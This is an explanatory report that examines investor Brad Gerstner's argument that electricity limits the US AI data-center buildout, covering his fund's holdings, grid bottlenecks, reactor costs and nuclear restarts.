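# Brad Gerstner on electricity as a limit on the US AI buildout

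## Who is Brad Gerstner, and why does an investor talk about electricity?

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor who founded Altimeter Capital in 2008 and still runs it. The firm invests in listed and private technology companies. Since 2024 he has argued that the United States needs far more electricity to build data centers for artificial intelligence, that much of it should come from nuclear plants, and that the government should approve those plants faster. He ties this to competition with China. He makes the case mostly on BG2, the podcast he hosts with the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, and on CNBC, where he is a regular guest.

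Electricity matters to an investor in technology stocks because AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips, thousands of them to a building, which earn nothing without power. Gerstner has taken to measuring computing by the electricity it draws. In *CNBC Halftime Report with Brad Gerstner* (2026), broadcast on June 12, he said that "this year we added 25 to 30 gigs of compute", meaning gigawatts. If power runs short, chip orders should eventually slow, which matters to Altimeter because it owns many shares in a chip company.

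### What Altimeter owns

That company is Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. According to HoldingsIntel's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP's holdings in NVIDIA Corporation*, Altimeter has reported Nvidia shares every quarter since the fourth quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out. On September 30, 2026, it held 10 million shares, worth $2.29 billion. Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings* (2026) shows $10.3 billion in US-listed holdings. Nvidia was the largest at 22.2%, followed by Meta at 11.9% and Cerebras, another AI chip company, at 9.8%.

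These figures come from Form 13F, a list that large investment managers must file with the US securities regulator every quarter. The form leaves out private companies, cash and bets on falling prices, so it misses some of Altimeter's largest AI deals.

On September 23, 2024, in BG2's *Ep16. Nuclear Update, AI Fast & Furious, State of VC* (2024), Gerstner confirmed that his firm, Altimeter, was talking with OpenAI, which was then raising money. Less than a minute earlier, he had praised the momentum behind nuclear power. Nine days later OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round at a valuation of $157 billion, and Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that Altimeter had taken part. In May 2026 Altimeter was one of four lead investors when Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter also owned part of SpaceX before its stock market debut in June 2026, and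 bought more in the offering. By then SpaceX was renting out AI data centers, and its customers included Anthropic, so Altimeter had invested in both the supplier and the customer.

According to an AI-written profile posted beside the transcript of episode 16, Gerstner said in 2026 that 80% of his capital had been in "memory and logic and compute" companies, meaning chips and the machines built from them. The profile may be unreliable. The same passage says he did not own Microsoft at the time, but Altimeter held more than a million Microsoft shares at the end of March, June and September. He may have sold the shares and bought them back, or the profile may misreport what he said.

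Still, the 80% is about right. Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP* lists 20 positions as of June 30, 2026. Chip companies, their suppliers and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, make up two-thirds of their total value. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and SpaceX, which all run large data centers, bring the share to 81%.

Does Altimeter own power companies too? Very little, and what it has bought runs mostly on gas. That list of 20 includes no utility, no reactor builder and no uranium miner, and neither do the ten largest positions of September. No Altimeter stake in a reactor company has turned up so far. Three smaller or private deals come closer:

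- **Bloom Energy**, which makes gas-fed fuel cells. MarketBeat (2026) reported that Altimeter bought 260,730 shares in the last quarter of 2025, worth about $22.7 million, or 0.3% of its listed holdings. By the end of June 2026 the position was gone.
- **Crusoe**, which builds data centers and develops the power for them. Altimeter joined a $1.38 billion round in October 2025, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) reported. Crusoe had 45 gigawatts of energy projects in its pipeline, according to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe closes Series E at $10.4B valuation, announces 45GW energy pipeline* (2025), and planned to run a data center on a small modular reactor by 2027.
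- **Boom Supersonic**, an aircraft developer that also makes gas turbines for AI data centers. Boom Supersonic (2025) named Altimeter among the investors in a $300 million round that December. Its first turbine customer was Crusoe.

Gerstner promotes nuclear power in public, but his fund's visible power investments are mainly in gas. The two are consistent, because a fund manager has to care how soon an investment earns money, and a gas turbine can start earning within a few years while a large reactor usually can't. But his investments do suggest that, as an investor, he needs electricity soon, whatever its source.

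Gerstner's financial interest is a guide to which of his claims need the most scrutiny. An investor with billions of dollars in AI chips has good reason to overstate future demand, play down the question of who pays for new power plants, and describe any halt in construction as a disaster. Some of his claims also deserve less weight because they rest on private conversations with companies he invests in, which outsiders can't check.

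Gerstner's financial interest doesn't prove him wrong, though. Whether data centers are waiting for power depends on substations and turbines, regardless of whether he owns Nvidia shares. People with different incentives have reached a similar view. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing capacity.

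If power stayed scarce, Altimeter's stake in data centers that are already connected could gain while its stake in future chip sales suffered. A shortage benefits companies that already have chips running. On CNBC in June 2026, Gerstner said SpaceX had sold computing "at a big premium" because "we are out of compute in this country". It's hard to tell from his portfolio alone which forecast about power would suit him best, but nearly any policy that lets companies keep building would suit him.

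### Gigawatts, grid connections and permits

Power is the rate at which something uses or produces electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses one gigawatt-hour of energy in an hour, or 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year if it draws that much the whole time.

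The Westinghouse AP1000, the most recent type of reactor that an American utility has completed, produces about 1.1 GW at full output. The operators of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, expect it to average a little over 90% of full output over a year. At 90%, an AP1000 would average 0.99 GW, roughly enough for a one-gigawatt data center, though the data center would need another supply while the reactor is down for refueling. Supplying a gigawatt with Boom's 42 MW gas turbines would take 24 of them, not counting spares.

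Companies now plan in multiples of that. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia announced data centers that would draw up to 10 GW, which is about as much as New York City uses, according to Fortune (2025). On BG2 in 2024 Gerstner imagined spending $10 billion on a 300 MW data center, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. When that much money is tied up in a building, every month spent waiting for a power line is expensive.

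Gerstner often uses the word "baseload", meaning electricity that a plant supplies steadily around the clock, because data centers run day and night. Nuclear plants provide this well, while solar panels and wind turbines need storage or a backup to do the same.

Electricity can reach the building in two main ways. The usual one is grid interconnection, in which the developer applies to the local utility or regional grid operator, whose engineers study whether the existing wires and transformers can carry the extra load. Somebody then has to pay for the upgrades and build them. New power plants go through a similar process to feed electricity in, so delays in connecting either the building or the plants can cause a shortage. The venture investor Vinod Khosla wrote in a 2026 opinion piece for Fortune that more than 2,600 GW of proposed projects were waiting to connect, over twice the grid's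 total installed capacity, and that waits ran to seven years. Khosla is another investor with a stake in the matter, and his total includes many proposals that will never be built.

The other way is for a company to put generators on its own site, "behind the meter", so that the electricity never passes through the public grid and there is no wait for a grid connection. Bloom Energy sells units the size of a shipping container that turn natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Axios' *In the AI boom, this energy company is suddenly flying high* (2026) attributed the company's appeal to its ability to deliver on-site power much faster than the traditional options, and its share price had risen more than 400% in a year. On-site power still requires fuel, equipment and permits.

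No single official could deliver the faster permitting Gerstner calls for, because permits come from many offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses every commercial reactor, for 40 years at first and then in extensions of up to 20. States also regulate nuclear plants. At Diablo Canyon, the California Public Utilities Commission approved new closing dates, the State Lands Commission leases the land for the cooling-water intake and outlet, and a third state agency regulates how the plant uses that water. A gas turbine needs no NRC license but does need an air permit, usually from a state or local agency. A long power line generally needs approval from each state it crosses, and the data center must meet local zoning rules.

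### What he has said, and how much of it is his

His public statements on power run as follows.

- **April 2024.** Episode 6 of BG2, *Ep6. AI Demand / Supply*, includes a chapter of almost 15 minutes on an AI "power gap" and the need for nuclear.
- **Late summer 2024.** Gerstner and Gurley record BG2's *Inside Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* on site and argue for keeping the plant open.
- **September 23, 2024.** In episode 16 Gerstner calls nuclear power "the prerequisite to all of AI".
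- **2025.** He returns to power in interviews, while Altimeter invests in Crusoe and Boom.
- **May 2026.** He warns against a data center moratorium, a government halt on new construction, probably in a CNBC interview on May 4.
- **June 12, 2026.** On CNBC he says the country has run out of computing capacity.
- **June 2026.** He hosts a BG2 episode with the investor Gavin Baker that has a chapter on AI spending and power constraints, according to The Transcript Desk, in *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*.

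Gerstner made all of these remarks in speech. He does write when he wants to persuade someone, as in October 2022, when he published an open letter telling Meta to cut staff and spend less on virtual reality. But no comparable letter or policy paper on electricity has turned up so far, nor a post on X that sets out his argument. We therefore have no document in which he defines his terms, gives sources for his figures or estimates what his proposals would cost.

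It would be unfair to hold a podcast to the standard of testimony, because people speak less carefully than they write. In the episode from Diablo Canyon, the hosts said they were not nuclear experts and promised to air corrections. In the same episode, Gerstner mentioned the price of AP1000s in South Korea, which has no AP1000s and builds a reactor of its own design. That mistake doesn't necessarily undermine his general point that other countries build reactors more cheaply, but it would invalidate an exact cost comparison.

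The transcripts of episode 6 and the Diablo Canyon visit have no speaker labels, so it can be hard to tell who is speaking. Episode 6 opens with someone saying that if nuclear fission were invented in 2024, people would be more excited about it than about AI. That line was Bill Gurley's, though it sounds like Gerstner. At Diablo Canyon, a speaker who has just greeted "Bill" credits him with it.

Speaker labels don't settle who said what either, because software often assigns them. The transcript of episode 16 puts both "Great to see you, Bill" and the reply to Brad under Gerstner's name, along with a long passage on small reactors in which both men seem to be speaking. It puts the $10 billion data center under Gurley's name, although the speaker says "think about this, Bill" as he introduces it. The best clues are in what the speakers say. Someone who addresses Bill or speaks for Altimeter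 is almost certainly Gerstner. The speaker who makes the "prerequisite" remark does both, since he goes straight on to confirm Altimeter's talks with OpenAI and then asks Bill for his view.

The 2026 warning about a moratorium is less well sourced, because it comes from the AI-written profile, which gives no date for it. In the profile, Gerstner also values Nvidia at "13 or 14 times fully taxed earnings". The same valuation appears in Podcast Digest's *CNBC Scott Wapner with Brad Gerstner at Milken Global* (2026), a summary of the May 4 interview, so May 4 is a good guess for the warning's date. The June 12 broadcast is better sourced, since its transcript names each speaker and the host addresses Gerstner directly.

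## Why does he think electricity limits the AI buildout, and is he right?

Gerstner argues that companies can build data centers only as fast as they can find power. He reasons that customers want more computing than companies can supply, and that supplying more takes more data centers, which need electricity day and night, but the country's steady supply has barely grown in twenty years. He is mostly right about the delays, since power does hold up many projects. He is less convincing about the cause, because much of what he treats as a lack of electricity is a lack of wires, turbines or finished buildings, and companies have found ways around some of these shortages.

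### From chips to power plants

"Power is the primitive for AI," a speaker says in BG2's 2024 episode from Diablo Canyon. In programming, a primitive is a basic part from which programmers build everything else. The transcript doesn't name the speaker, but it is almost certainly Gerstner, because the speaker goes on to complain that China is taking American technology, and Gurley rejects that complaint later in the episode. Gerstner also called AI the primitive of robotics on CNBC in June 2026, in a transcript that does name him.

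Gerstner's concern about electricity came from forecasting. At the plant, he recalled that he and Gurley had started talking about nuclear power because "when you model out the need for data center capacity" over five to ten years, baseload generation has to grow much faster than it has in two decades. He didn't describe the model or say how many gigawatts would be needed.

The first step in Gerstner's argument, that demand exceeds supply, is harder to establish than it sounds. In September 2024 he cited Microsoft's chief technology officer and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who both said they couldn't keep up with orders. He added in the same episode of BG2 that AI companies were short of computing to run their models. Gurley replied that the shortage might be financial, since a new feature could cost far more to run than customers paid for it. A year later OpenAI's chief executive,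 Sam Altman, made the related point to Gerstner that demand for computing, like demand for energy, means little without a price.

Prices since then support Gerstner's view. In June 2026 his partner at Altimeter, Clark Tang, estimated that the earnings from a gigawatt of computing had risen from perhaps $20 billion at best at the start of the year to $30 billion or more, according to The Transcript Desk. Tang has the same financial interest as Gerstner, but prices don't usually rise when supply is plentiful.

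The show notes of BG2's *AI Demand / Supply* link to a page from a trade group of electrical manufacturers to support the claim that the supply of baseload power has been flat. Utilities built little because total demand barely grew, so flat supply doesn't prove a shortage. An investor quoted by Ramp (2026), a financial software company, said that makers of transformers, the machines that step grid voltage down to a level buildings can use, had cut production because demand for electricity had hardly grown for decades. Then AI orders arrived all at once. The flat years matter mostly because they left the country with too few factories and crews to expand the power supply quickly.

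### Microsoft's unplugged chips

The best evidence for Gerstner's view came from a guest on BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, released on October 31, 2025. Gerstner noted that Microsoft and Google both said they would have grown faster with more chips. He then asked Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether they agreed with Huang that there was almost no chance of a computing surplus in the next two to three years.

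Nadella corrected Gerstner, saying that Microsoft's biggest problem was getting power and finishing buildings near it fast enough. Without both, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", which was his problem that day. He lacked "warm shells", buildings with power and cooling ready for the servers. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* confirms that the words were Nadella's.

This is good evidence because Nadella brought up power himself, when Gerstner had asked about a surplus. It is also an admission, since idle chips lose value. But it describes one company over a short period, and a warm shell can be unavailable because a substation is missing or just because the building is unfinished. In the same conversation, Altman predicted that a glut would come "for sure" at some point, and warned that very cheap energy available at scale would hurt companies that had already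 signed contracts.

Gerstner has said very little about the grid. Near the end of that interview, he asked Nadella about power in the United States, "both production, the grid, et cetera", as part of a long question about American industry. Nadella answered with a story about the suppliers around a Wisconsin data center. At Diablo Canyon, Gerstner said that most developers want to build right next to their source of electricity. That makes sense if power lines are the constraint, but he didn't say they were. No estimate from him of spare grid capacity or the cost of new lines has turned up so far.

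### How SpaceX gets power

By June 2026, discussion on BG2 had shifted from power plants to the skill of securing power. Gerstner's guests that month included Gavin Baker and Andrew Fox of the investment firm Atreides Management. Fox described shortages of both power and chips. He said a gigawatt data center costs about $60 billion, with $35 billion spent on chips and $25 billion on land, building, power and cooling. Baker described a "watt-constrained world", in which the best chip does the most work per unit of electricity, even if it costs more.

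In such a world, Gerstner argued, SpaceX has an edge. He told CNBC that, by Huang's account, the company had done in a hundred days what took others two to three years. Baker's figure was 122 days. Asked whether SpaceX could secure the "land, power, and chips" for more sites, Gerstner called it a high-probability yes. He also asked whom a turbine maker like GE Vernova would favor with its limited output, SpaceX's AI business or a startup. Suppliers prefer a customer who will switch the machines on soon. (The speaker label on that remark may be wrong.)

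The AI-written profile beside BG2's episode 16 gives a neater version of the claim, that nobody is better than Elon Musk at "turning those electrons into tokens", the fragments of text that AI models process. The profile dates the line to the June 12 broadcast, but it isn't in the public part of the transcript. Gerstner may therefore not have used those words, though the idea is his.

His praise for SpaceX is in tension with his larger claim that electricity limits the buildout. If one company can power a giant data center in four months while others wait for years, the shortage is of turbines and people who know how to use them, not of electricity itself. Tang said that only two or three companies could reliably engineer a data center with its own power supply. But SpaceX's speed doesn't show that everyone could go faster, because the turbines it gets are then unavailable to others.

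### Which shortage is it?

Former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman told Resources, a publication on energy and environmental economics, that American data centers used about 21 GW a couple of years ago and that the consultancy McKinsey expects that to pass 70 GW. So the country needs roughly 50 GW more for data centers, the output of about 45 large reactors. A speaker in Dartmouth's *Energy Experts Tackle AI's Voracious Appetite for Electricity* cited an estimate from the research firm Rhodium that AI accounts for 40 to 80 percent of current growth in electricity demand, with factories and electrification making up much of the rest.

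Tesla co-founder JB Straubel told Fortune (2026) in June that more than half of all data center projects are behind schedule. He now runs a company that sells batteries for storing power, so he stands to gain if electricity is seen as the cause. Big construction projects also often run late for ordinary reasons, so the delays can't all be attributed to electricity. Four shortages could be contributing to them.

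One is **generation**, meaning too few power plants to meet peak demand. In Fortune (2026), Laura Swett, who chairs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, said "We're on the brink of a cliff in our country" and called for new plants as quickly as possible. Gerstner usually has this shortage in mind when he calls for more baseload.

Another is **grid interconnection**. Vinod Khosla argued in Fortune that "the bottleneck is not electricity. It's grid capacity", meaning the ability to deliver power to the right place at the right time. A developer may be waiting for a substation upgrade scheduled for 2029 while nearby plants have spare power. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that AI labs have requested roughly a terawatt (1,000 GW) of grid connections. That is about fourteen times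 McKinsey's forecast for all US data centers, so most of it can't be real demand. Speculative requests still slow the queue because engineers have to study them.

Another constraint is **equipment**. Turbines and transformers come from a few factories, so a developer with land, permits and money may still have to wait for a delivery slot. The last constraint is **finished buildings**, which Nadella lacked. Meta has tried to shorten the wait for buildings by putting servers in large tents, aiming for a build time of six months, according to the same SemiAnalysis interview.

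Each of these constraints needs a different solution. A new reactor in another county doesn't help a data center delayed by an overloaded substation. On-site turbines avoid the substation but lengthen the wait for turbines. When Gerstner says that power limits AI, he could mean any of the four constraints, and building more power plants directly addresses only one.

Shortages of other inputs could also limit the buildout. Processors are scarce, and Tang thought SpaceX might have secured up to a fifth of Nvidia's next generation, leaving less for everyone else. Memory chips are scarce too, and Gerstner opened the June episode by asking about the state of both. One way to tell which input is the limit is to see what is sitting idle. Microsoft had idle chips in 2025 because it lacked buildings to put them in. By June 2026, the description of Gerstner's CNBC appearance summed up his view as "no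 such thing as a dark GPU", meaning that no installed AI chip goes unused. That shows strong demand, but it would be true whether chips or power limited the next data center.

Skilled labor is harder to measure. A panelist at the Dartmouth event doubted many forecasts because "there is not enough concrete, not enough labor, not enough grid interconnection" to meet their deadlines. The shortage of electricians is also part of the power shortage, since a turbine can't supply electricity until someone wires it up.

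Money may turn out to be the tightest limit, and Gerstner's own remarks support that view. The Transcript Desk's heading for the June discussion of AI spending includes "power constraints", but the speakers barely mention power. Gerstner expected companies to spend about $1.5 trillion in 2027, while the AI labs took in perhaps $300 billion in revenue. He said that free cash flow at the seven largest technology companies had fallen about 80% from a few years before, and that chip stocks would take "a massive hit" as soon as investors got nervous. He thought revenue was growing fast enough to justify the spending. If he is wrong, investors could stop the buildout while there are still power plants to connect.

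### Could data centers use the grid's idle hours?

The strongest reply to Gerstner is that utilities build for the hours of highest demand, so a data center that doesn't draw power from the grid during those hours doesn't require new capacity. When Gerstner and Gurley visited Diablo Canyon, much of California was above 100 degrees, and the plant's vice president told them that the state had restricted maintenance work because it expected such high demand. On a mild spring night, many of the state's power plants are little used. Varun Sivaram, who founded the startup Emerald AI to make data centers flexible, compared the grid in Fortune (2025) to a highway with a "peak rush hour just a few hours per month".

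Jim Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, has estimated that the country's combined-cycle gas plants could supply about 50 GW of data centers if new customers agreed to cut back when the grid was strained. These plants, which gain efficiency by using their exhaust heat to make more electricity, run at 50 to 55% of capacity and could run at 70% under that arrangement. The estimate comes from a reader's summary in a comment on a transcript published by the energy writer Robert Bryce.

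The arithmetic is sound. Going from 50–55% to 70% is a gain of 15 to 20 percentage points, which would yield 50 GW from a fleet of 250 to 333 GW, and the American fleet is in that range. Fifty gigawatts is also about the entire increase McKinsey forecasts. On paper, existing gas plants could power most of the growth Gerstner worries about without new reactors.

It should also suit the data centers. Gerstner put SpaceX's deal with Anthropic at $22 billion to $23 billion per gigawatt per year. At the lower figure, a one-gigawatt site that shut down completely for the worst 1% of hours, about 88 hours a year, would lose $220 million a year in revenue. Waiting one extra month for a grid connection would cost about $1.8 billion, as much as eight years of shutdowns. A company that believes these prices should accept the interruptions, and it could use batteries to keep running through some of them.

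But Burke's 50 GW is a national total, and a gas plant with spare output in one state doesn't help a data center behind a congested line in another. Plants that run harder burn more gas and need more repairs. Burke also stands to gain, because Vistra owns gas plants and would like to sell more power from them. And all the data centers in a region would have to reliably cut back in the same hours, or other customers would lose power.

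Heatmap reported that both suppliers and customers strongly opposed a proposal for mandatory shutoffs of new large users, and that it is now on hold. Critics thought it would end the old rule that a utility must serve whoever asks. Voluntary deals look more promising. In Cleaning Up's *AI Has An Electricity Problem*, the head of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, discussed how flexibility could get data centers connected sooner.

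Flexible demand weakens Gerstner's argument more than any other workaround, because it challenges his assumption that data centers need steady power. If they can cut their use when electricity is scarcest, the country is short of electricity for perhaps a hundred hours a year and needs much less new baseload than he thinks. His best answer is that companies have so far preferred to buy their own generators, even though flexibility looks cheaper.

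### Bringing their own gas

Buying generators has become normal. Latitude Media reported that Meta would fund ten gas plants for a single campus in Louisiana, with enough capacity to power South Dakota. Fortune (2026) reported that the power company NRG has arranged for 5.4 GW of gas turbines for data center campuses under its "bring your own power" model, in which the technology companies pay and NRG builds. The SemiAnalysis interview called on-site gas the only near-term solution, with nuclear and solar years away from the necessary scale.

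Latitude Media reported that the cost of new generation of every kind, gas included, was converging on $100 per megawatt-hour. At that rough figure, a gigawatt running all year would cost about $876 million, compared with about $526 million at the six cents per kilowatt-hour that Gerstner quoted for Diablo Canyon on his visit. At SpaceX's prices, the $350 million difference equals about six days of revenue. The real gap is probably wider, since a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and has to bear any rise in the price of gas. A company that can start six months sooner will still pay the difference.

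These numbers support part of Gerstner's case. Companies wouldn't buy private power plants if they could connect to the grid quickly, and speed matters more to them than the price of electricity. But the same purchases undercut the claim that the nation's baseload supply limits how fast the buildout can go. A data center with its own turbines can open even if the grid hasn't grown. It depends instead on how many turbines manufacturers can make, and each new order lengthens the wait for the next customer.

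## What does he want built, and what stands in the way?

Gerstner wants the United States to keep every reactor it has, restart the ones it closed, and build new ones in batches, with the government and the big technology companies sharing the cost. Both the government and the companies have since put money into old reactors, which cost less than new ones. New reactors remain slow and very expensive to build, and his explanation for that is only partly convincing.

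He set out most of this in the 2024 episode from Diablo Canyon. Dashes in the unlabeled transcript mark most changes of speaker, which usually makes it possible to tell the two hosts apart. On that reading, Gerstner proposed to:

- close no more reactors, and bring back closed ones that are "easy enough" to restart
- run Diablo Canyon for 15 years beyond 2030
- build AP1000s in clusters of five to ten over about a decade
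- consolidate the approvals a plant needs, and loosen export controls so that American firms can sell reactors abroad
- have the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, form a consortium that pays for reactors jointly with Washington
- try small modular reactors (SMRs), which companies would make largely in factories, and newer designs that use coolants such as liquid sodium

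Gurley proposed a more drastic approach, a nuclear version of the Manhattan Project (the wartime program that built the atomic bomb), in which a hand-picked team would work outside the usual rules. He also wanted to rewrite the NRC's regulations from scratch and bar lawsuits against new plants. Gerstner thought the government could regulate the industry better, but he credited regulation with making it "incredibly safe".

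### What a reactor costs

Gurley said in the episode that the two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost about $30 billion for 2.2 GW, or over $13 billion per gigawatt, while China and South Korea build similar plants for about $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Gerstner called the gap "give or take four times". By Gurley's figures, it is more than five times, though Gerstner had suggested that the pandemic made Vogtle unusually expensive.

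Later figures put Vogtle's cost even higher, at about $35 billion with financing, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The Asian figure is probably an "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest, so the gap is hard to measure. South Korea also charges far more abroad than at home. In June 2025 its state nuclear company signed a contract to build two reactors in the Czech Republic for about $18 billion, or roughly $9 billion per gigawatt. The Czechs couldn't get the $2.5 billion per gigawatt that Gurley suggests America could pay for Korean reactors.

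Gerstner's most concrete idea was to add four reactors at Diablo Canyon, which has two but has room for six. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could have one each, with a data center next door. He gave no total, but four AP1000s would supply 4.4 GW. Based on the prices in the episode, they would cost $60 billion at Vogtle's price and $11 billion at China's. Gurley calculated that Diablo Canyon itself cost about $6.4 billion per gigawatt in today's money. At that price, the four new reactors would cost about $28 billion.

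Even a $60 billion price might not deter these buyers, because it comes to $13.6 billion per gigawatt, and the data center itself costs around $60 billion per gigawatt by Andrew Fox's estimate. But California law is another obstacle. For half a century, the state has banned new reactors until the federal government finds a permanent site for spent fuel (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*). The law requires that site however little fuel there is, so the ban applies even though, as the hosts marveled, all the country's spent fuel would fit on a football field. In August 2026 the Legislature passed a bill to study lifting part of the ban.

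### Why American reactors cost more

Gerstner blamed three things equally ("a third, a third, a third"). The first was time. He said a plant takes 12 to 15 years in the United States and six to eight in China or South Korea, and he attributed the difference to regulation. The other two were labor and the lack of repeat builds, which leaves America without practiced suppliers, workers and regulators.

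The weights are a rough guess, and the one for time looks too high if he meant interest. If a builder spends evenly over the construction period and pays 8% annual interest, stretching construction from 7 years to 14 raises the final bill by about 36%. That adds $0.9 billion to a reactor that would have cost $2.5 billion, much less than the $3.7 billion that makes up a third of the gap with China. Delay has other costs, such as paying crews while they wait for parts, but bad construction causes those as much as slow approval does.

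Vogtle's problems came mostly from bad construction, and a faster license would not have fixed them. The NRC licensed the plant's new reactors in February 2012, but they did not enter service until July 2023 and April 2024, more than eleven years later. The builders had started with an unfinished design, and Westinghouse went bankrupt partway through. Regulation played some part, since the builders needed the NRC's approval to change the design as they went.

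Regulators' fees don't explain much either. Gurley complained that the NRC charges by the hour and that a startup can expect to pay the agency about $60 million before its first approval. That could bankrupt a startup, but it is 0.2% of what Vogtle cost.

Gerstner himself noticed a problem with blaming regulation. South Korea modeled its regulator on the American one, he told Gurley, so regulation "doesn't explain why we have this massive price differential". He concluded that lawsuits might matter more, and pointed to Friends of the Earth, which fought Diablo Canyon for years. But South Korea has also built a steady series of similar reactors, which could explain the price difference just as well. And Maureen Zawalick, the Diablo Canyon vice president who showed the hosts around, had already told them that the "main driver" of the 2016 decision to close the plant was a set of official forecasts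 that California wouldn't need it.

Even if Gerstner was right about how much each cause adds to US nuclear costs, his program wouldn't bring them down to Asian levels. He thought America could shorten approvals and build plants repeatedly, but couldn't do much about wages. By his weights, eliminating all the extra cost from slow approvals and the lack of repeat building would lower Vogtle's cost from $13.6 billion per gigawatt to about $6.2 billion. That is roughly what Diablo Canyon cost in today's money, and two and a half times the Chinese price.

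### Does the fifth reactor cost half as much?

Clusters matter to Gerstner because he expects reactors to get cheaper with practice. He said the first plant always costs more, "even in the United States", but "by plant five, it was cut in half", and by plant ten the cost had fallen 70%. He spoke as if this had already happened, but it can't have happened with AP1000s in America, where utilities have started only four and finished two. *Another nuclear zombie to restart* (Three Mile Island Alert, 2025) recounts how work on the other two, at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, stopped in 2017 after delays and cost overruns.

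A forecast that the cost of a reactor will halve by the fifth one built and fall 70% by the tenth is very optimistic. Economists often assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the number of units built doubles. On that assumption, reactor costs would have to fall about 26% per doubling to halve by the fifth, and about 30% per doubling to fall 70% by the tenth. Solar panel costs have fallen around 20% per doubling, even though factories make panels by the million. France built dozens of similar reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, but the later ones generally cost more per gigawatt than the early ones. South Korea's reactors did get cheaper, and repetition probably does help when the same crews build the same design repeatedly.

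Gurley replied "Perhaps", since he could think of few big American projects that had come in cheaply. A moment later one of the hosts said that a 70% cut, which he thought nuclear needed to compete with gas, was "hard to see". The remark sounds like Gurley's, but the dashes in the transcript suggest it was Gerstner's, even though he had just said that the tenth plant achieves a 70% cut. Gurley also said later that he didn't know whether the price gap was solvable.

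SMRs are meant to avoid the problem by moving the work into factories. Gerstner said the Navy has about a hundred of them at sea and imagined putting the ships on land. The Navy's safety record is fair evidence that small reactors work, but its reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which American commercial plants don't use, and the Navy doesn't have to sell electricity at a profit. Gurley pointed out that a new Chinese plant of an advanced design had cost far more than Vogtle. Gerstner answered that any first unit is expensive, which is true but doesn't settle who would pay for it.

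### Gas and who pays

Gerstner argued that new nuclear plants needed a public-private partnership like the federal support for chip factories, although he and Gurley both expected the chip program to struggle. He called America "incredibly lucky" to have so much natural gas, but thought that because of it, the country would build no solar or wind if left to the market, and nobody would invest enough in new nuclear plants.

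He was right about the market. The Associated Press article *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that the three plants owners now want to restart all shut before their licenses ran out, largely because their electricity was too expensive. Replacing the one in Iowa with cheaper sources such as wind was supposed to save customers $300 million.

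In 2024, Gerstner treated gas as a cheap competitor that nuclear couldn't beat without help, and he ended the episode hoping to reduce the country's dependence on fossil fuels. No later interview has turned up in which he calls for new gas plants or backs a particular permitting bill, but he speaks in public so often that one may well exist.

### What has happened to his proposals

Diablo Canyon has the federal half of what Gerstner wanted. On April 2, 2026, the NRC (2026) renewed the licenses of its two reactors to November 2044 and August 2045. But the Office of the Governor of California (2026) noted the same day that state law still lets them run only through 2030. The renewal also illustrates the case for consolidating approvals. PG&E, the utility that owns the plant, applied to the NRC in November 2023, but the NRC couldn't act until a regional water board had approved the last state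 permits in February 2026.

In 2024 Gerstner hoped that Governor Gavin Newsom would announce the 15-year extension within 24 months. Shortly before the 24 months ended, Baustin (2026) reported in *Gavin Newsom says he won’t extend operations for California’s sole nuclear power* that Newsom would leave the question to the next administration. His successor takes office in January 2027. In a letter to legislators, *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), the American Nuclear Society warned that waiting until then would leave little time, because PG&E needs about two years to buy fuel. It also wrote that candidates for governor from both parties supported an extension. But two days before the letter, Patteson (2026) reported in *Becerra avoids backing nuclear energy in bid to govern power-starved California* that one of the candidates, Xavier Becerra, was avoiding the commitment.

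The extension is probably the best bargain on Gerstner's list. An MIT analysis that the society cited found that running the plant through 2045 would save customers from $7.6 billion to more than $20 billion. Still, state regulators approved nearly $934 million on December 3, 2026, to keep the plant open through 2027, and PG&E expects the average bill to rise about 1%, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *Regulators approve $934 million to keep Diablo Canyon running through 2027* (2026).

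**Nuclear restarts** have gone further than almost anyone expected in 2024. The Energy Department is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three plants with a combined 2.25 GW. The loans come to about $2 billion per gigawatt, less than China's price for a new reactor. But the Associated Press pointed out that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it.

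- **Palisades, Michigan**, is closest. Its owner, Holtec, planned to supply the grid in October 2025, then in early 2026. On August 30, 2026, a fuel assembly tilted during loading, and Holtec stopped work with no new date, according to Arney (2026), in *Refueling paused at Palisades nuclear power plant*. By late October Holtec had retrieved the assembly, using a machine it built in two weeks, as World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026) describes.
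- **Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania**, is the restart Gerstner celebrated in September 2024. The owner, Constellation, planned to spend $1.6 billion on the 835 MW reactor, according to Canary Media's *The hottest trend in nuclear power*. It passed its environmental review in September 2026, as World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported, using the plant's new name. Constellation aims to generate before the end of 2027, according to Acharya (2026), in *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*.
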